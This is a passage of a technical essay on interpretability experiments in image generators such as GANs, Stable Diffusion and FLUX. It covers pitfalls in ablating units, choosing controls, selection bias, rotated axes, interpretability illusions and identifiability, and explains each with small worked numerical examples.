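| Bees, books and other objects in Stable Diffusion | Sparse features | Names based on overlap with outlines | Object in the chosen quadrant: 80% | Random guess: 25% | Examples |
| Unusual colours in FLUX | Features from transcoders | Contributions in a feature graph | Requested colour: 82.1% | Features chosen in other ways | Count of destroyed objects |

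The last column has the weakest evidence. Only the rewriting experiment by Bau and colleagues measured how much changed outside the target across thousands of pictures. In the FLUX test, annotators recorded whether the object remained, but not whether its surroundings changed.

### Which other objects to count

A unit that controls green texture can look like a tree unit if the experimenter counts too few classes. Suppose that zeroing one unit in a church generator reduces trees from 10 to 4 percent of all pixels, while buildings rise from 35 to 37 percent because fewer trees stand in front of them. Those two classes alone suggest that the unit is selective for trees. But lawns have also fallen from 12 to 5 percent and hedges from 2 to 0.8 percent, so all three plant classes have lost about 60 percent of their pixels. Zeroing the unit removed most of the trees because they had green leaves,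 and it left the bare winter trees in place.

Buildings were an easy comparison because they share little colour or texture with trees. Classes that resemble the target or usually appear beside it are more informative. Dividing the target itself, for example into leafy and bare trees, also helps because a texture unit should affect the two differently.

For the real tree units, Bau and colleagues give buildings as an example of what stays unchanged. They had already run a segmentation model on 10,000 pictures to count tree pixels, so counting every other class would have taken little extra work. Someone would still have to look at the pictures, because a segmentation model that relies on colour might miss a tree whose leaves had only turned brown.

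### Objects encoded across several units

The opposite mistake is to miss a separation that exists. Let $t$ be the amount of tree at a position and $b$ the amount of building, and suppose a layer has two units:

$$r_1 = t + b, \qquad r_2 = t - b.$$

Later layers can recover both amounts, since $t = (r_1 + r_2)/2$ and $b = (r_1 - r_2)/2$. At a tree, the units have the values $(1, 1)$. Zeroing the first leaves $(0, 1)$, so the later layers compute $t = 0.5$, or half a tree. At a wall, the values are $(1, -1)$, and zeroing the first unit leaves half a wall. Zeroing the second unit instead also halves both. An experimenter who tested one unit at a time would conclude that the layer doesn't separate trees from buildings.

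Subtracting $t$ from both units instead changes their values to $(b, -b)$, which removes the tree completely and leaves the building unchanged. The layer therefore has separate tree and building variables, but each is a direction that combines the two units.

Besserve and colleagues argue that when neurons' activity is closely tied, asking what a single neuron represents may not be meaningful, and that interventions should target the group instead.

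Watermark removal is a real example. Bau and colleagues removed watermarks from a picture by zeroing 30 units, then used that picture as the target for a rank-one change. They expected the change to only loosely approximate the 30-unit ablation, but it removed watermarks more completely and more specifically.

### Zero may be an abnormal value

Setting a unit to zero switches it off only if zero is close to its usual value where the object is absent. If a unit has the value 9 at trees and 6 everywhere else, a tree raises its value by 3, but zeroing the unit lowers it by 6 even where there is no tree. The later layers then receive a value that never occurred in training, and the damage this causes may have little to do with trees.

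Mean ablation replaces a unit's value with its average. If a unit is 9 at trees and 6 elsewhere, and trees occupy 10 percent of positions, the average is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3, which is close to the value for "no tree". But if a unit is 10 at trees and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1, which leaves a faint tree signal at every position, so setting the unit to zero would be better.

Resampled ablation copies the value from another generated picture, so the unit always takes a value that the generator produces. The exchanges by Besserve and colleagues are of this type. If the experimenter picks the other picture at random, some of the copied values will come from trees, and the average effect will mix removals with insertions. Copying only from places without trees avoids this. Taking all 20 values from the same place also keeps them consistent with one another, although the generator may still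 be unable to produce them together with the values of the other 492 units.

Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$\mathbf{a}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\Big[L\big(f(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}),\ f(\mathbf{r}_U, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}})\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ measures the difference between the picture after ablation and the original. Any damage that remains is then unlikely to come from a badly chosen constant. If the later layers were linear and $L$ were the squared error, the best constant would be the mean. A test of tree removal should exclude the tree pixels from $L$. Otherwise the search will preserve some of the trees, because that keeps the pictures similar.

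The published GAN experiments make removals only by setting units to zero. In the control for artifact units, zeroing 20 random units in the same layer hardly changed the pictures' realism score. This suggests that zeroing a few units isn't generally destructive, though zero may still be an abnormal value for the tree units.

Insertions carry a similar risk at the high end of the range, since a large value can saturate units in later layers, as Besserve and colleagues warn. The risk is probably greatest for edits that multiply sparse features or transcoder features far beyond their usual strength.

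### When other parts of the network compensate

An ablation may also understate what a component does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. An experimenter who measured only the final output would underestimate what the ablated layer normally does.

Redundancy can also hide an effect. If a generator draws a tree whenever either of two units is high, zeroing one changes nothing, but zeroing both removes the tree. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, which shows that the units can replace each other. The kitchen generator that often drew windows without its window unit may well work this way.

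In compensation, unlike redundancy, another part of the network changes its activity in response to the ablation. In a GAN, the other units of the same layer can't do this, since the generator has already computed them, but later layers can. The most developed version of the Progressive GAN, for example, divides the activations at each position by their root mean square. If a later layer had only two units, with values of 3 and 4, this would change them to 0.85 and 1.13. If an earlier ablation reduced the first value from 3 to 0, the second would become 1.41 instead of 1.13, an increase of 25 percent. Removing a strong tree signal could therefore strengthen a weaker one.

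Diffusion models have more ways to restore an object, because the network runs again with the prompt at every step and information can bypass an edited block. Diffusion transformers may also allow such bypasses, since they too have connections that carry activations past each block, although Tinaz and colleagues expect otherwise.

An experimenter can detect compensation by removing units in larger and larger groups and recording which later activations change. In a diffusion model, repeating the ablation at every step also helps. Even if an ablation stops a generator from drawing an object, the generator may still hold information about it.

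### Choosing units by the score that judges them

Suppose none of a layer's 512 units has any effect on trees, but each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The 20 units with the highest measured effects would still average about 2.2 points, only because the experimenter selected the highest measurements. If the same 20 units were measured again on new pictures, their average would fall to about zero.

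Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in a part of their 2020 paper that concerns a classifier, VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They ranked 512 units by how much removing each one harmed the recognition of ski resorts in the training photographs. They then removed the highest-ranked units and tested the classifier on photographs that it had not seen in training:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scene types |
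|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

This design is stronger than any of the removals from generated scenes because it tests the chosen units on new data and measures the effect on every other class. The last row also shows that the 20 units are nearly enough by themselves to recognise ski resorts. A generator couldn't pass an equivalent of that last test, because a picture with only tree units active would have no ground or sky, but the first two checks would work on generators too.

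In the conference-room experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units by searching for a large causal effect, then reported the effect of removing those same units. Despite the similarity to the mistake described above, overfitting to particular pictures is probably a small problem, because the search drew new latent vectors as it ran and the reported figures come from 1,000 random pictures. The search also intervened at individual positions, while the final test removed the units from the whole picture.

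However, the search and the final test used the same segmentation model. The search could favour units whose removal stops that model from detecting chairs that people can still see. Testing on new pictures wouldn't reveal this, but using a second segmentation model or human raters would.

Bau and colleagues flagged artifact units by eye and then tested them with FID and human raters. Using separate criteria to choose and test the units was useful, as a second, automatic method of choosing them shows. The researchers generated 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 in which it was most active. Only half of the 20 units with the worst scores were among those flagged by eye. Had they used FID both to choose the units and to test them, they would have chosen a rather different set, and FID alone could not have shown which set was better.

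Selection can also depend on an arbitrary threshold, because researchers often name a feature from the pictures in which its activation exceeds one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a slight change in the threshold can replace many of these pictures and lead to a different name. They propose giving every picture a weight that rises smoothly with the activation. In an artificial test, both methods started with an average activation of 6. Raising that average by 0.08 changed the set chosen by threshold by 0.032 and the weighted set by 0.015, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

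Zhou and colleagues mainly apply their method to DINOv3, which analyses images instead of generating them, but the names given to sparse features in generators also depend on thresholds. An experimenter could name the features at several thresholds and keep only those whose names stay the same.

### Random units, rotated axes and untrained networks

Comparing chosen units with random ones tests whether the effect depends on which units are zeroed. The comparison is fair only if zeroing the random units removes about as much activation. If the tree units have an average activation of 8 and the random ones 2, zeroing the tree units is a much larger change, whatever they encode. A random set may also include units that match the target object. In the living-room generator, where 65 of the 512 units matched sofas, 20 random units would include two or three sofa units on average.

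A random-unit control doesn't show that individual units are the right variables. For that, one can rotate the layer's axes. Let $Q$ be a random rotation, so that every new coordinate in $\mathbf{r}' = Q\mathbf{r}$ mixes all the old units. If the rest of the generator begins by undoing the rotation, the picture stays exactly the same:

$$f'(\mathbf{r}') = f(Q^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r}') = f(\mathbf{r}).$$

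The experimenter can then match the new coordinates with object classes and ablate them in the same way as the original units. If the new coordinates match trees and control whether trees appear as well as the original units do, the original units are not special.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran the matching half of this test on an image classifier in *Network Dissection*. After a random rotation, far fewer distinct visual concepts matched individual coordinates, although the network classified images just as well. The matches therefore depended on the network's own axes, not just on the information in the layer. Bau and colleagues don't report this test for their GANs. It would be worth running because a generator layer may divide its work among units differently from a classifier layer.

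Rotation can also uncover structure. In the example with $t + b$ and $t - b$, a rotation by 45 degrees gives one axis for trees and one for buildings. A random rotation is unlikely to produce such axes in 512 dimensions, so researchers search for them with methods such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A suitable control for those methods is a change of equal size along a random direction.

Chen and colleagues used an untrained network as a control for their probes. This kind of control tests whether a method finds structure that training didn't create. It is hard to apply to ablation, because an untrained generator draws no trees to remove.

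### A direction that works through an unused pathway

Searching for directions creates a risk that ablating ordinary units largely avoids. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a change along one direction can make a network behave as if a feature had changed, even though the effect passes through a pathway that is normally dormant. They studied language models, but a linear generator with three units is enough to illustrate the problem. Let $t$ be 1 if the picture has a tree and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the amount of tree in the output:

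$$\mathbf{r} = (t,\ 0,\ t), \qquad y = 2r_2 + r_3 .$$

Unit 1 always matches the tree but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. The generator draws trees with unit 3.

Now take the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. Because $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v} = t/\sqrt{2}$, a probe along this direction predicts trees perfectly. To add a tree, the experimenter copies the value along $\mathbf{v}$ from a picture with a tree, $\mathbf{r}'$, into one without:

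$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{r} + (\mathbf{r}'\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v} = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad y = 2 \times 0.5 + 0 = 1 .$$

A full tree appears, although unit 3 has not changed. The direction passes both a probe test and an intervention test, yet the generator never uses it to draw trees. It works because unit 1 supplies the information about the tree and changing unit 2 makes the tree appear.

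Copying only the part of $\mathbf{v}$ that can affect the output exposes the problem. This part is unit 2, which is 0 in both pictures, so copying it adds no tree. Another warning sign is that unit 2 took the value 0.5, which it never does in ordinary use. In a real generator, an experimenter could check whether the altered activations stay within their usual range in the directions that affect the picture.

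Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it could reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. These objections concern how to define an illusion and how often one arises, and don't affect the arithmetic of the example. Makelov and colleagues don't reject this type of intervention either.

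The foreground edits in Stable Diffusion are more exposed to this problem than the removal of trees from churches. Chen and colleagues altered activations with Adam, whose steps depend only weakly on the size of the gradient. An activation with a tiny probe weight can therefore move about as far as one with a large weight, and some of these activations may hardly vary during ordinary generation. The edits may still have used the model's normal pathway, but the object's new position doesn't establish that. By contrast, an ablation can't activate a dormant unit directly, because zeroing a unit that is already at zero has no effect.

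### What pictures alone cannot determine

Even perfect interventions on one generator wouldn't show that training on pictures has to produce separate variables for objects. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result about latent vectors $\mathbf{z}$ with at least two components, all statistically independent. For any such $\mathbf{z}$, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $g$ for which $g(\mathbf{z})$ has the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$, but every component of $g(\mathbf{z})$ depends on every component of $\mathbf{z}$.

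The simplest example uses two independent numbers, $z_1$ for the amount of tree and $z_2$ for the size of the building, each with a standard normal distribution. Define

$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

$z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are also independent and standard normal. One generator could take $(z_1, z_2)$ as its input, and another could take $(z'_1, z'_2)$ and begin by converting them back. Changing one input number would affect only one object in the first generator but both objects in the second. Both generators would produce the same pictures equally often, so no number of unlabelled pictures could show which one is right. Besserve and colleagues cite this work to support the point that independence alone doesn't determine a representation.

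The theorem has limited relevance here because it places no restrictions on the generator. A real network's architecture and training method make some representations much easier to learn than others. Convolutional layers, for instance, apply the same operation at each position, which may favour variables that represent a tree anywhere in the picture. The theorem also leaves open what a given trained network has learned, which interventions can examine directly.

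The data can't guarantee the same result in another generator. Training several copies from different random starting weights would show how consistently tree variables appear. Varying the architecture while keeping the photographs the same would show how much the result depends on the network's design.

### Generators that outside researchers can test

All these interventions require access to a generator's weights, because the experimenter has to stop the computation at a chosen layer and change its values. Anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1[schnell] and FLUX.1[dev], as well as the more recent FLUX.2[dev] and the original Qwen-Image. Outsiders can vary the prompts they give Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT Image models or Midjourney and measure the pictures, but they can't remove a unit or write a new position into the activations. The companies' own researchers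 could, as Google's further training of Nano Banana Pro shows.

Some tests require more than downloadable weights. To show that a combination of objects is new, researchers also need to know what the training pictures contained, and to compare a generator with an otherwise identical one trained without captions, they need to train both. The church and kitchen GANs are small by current standards and were trained on public LSUN photographs, so they remain useful for controls that would be too expensive or impossible on the leading systems.
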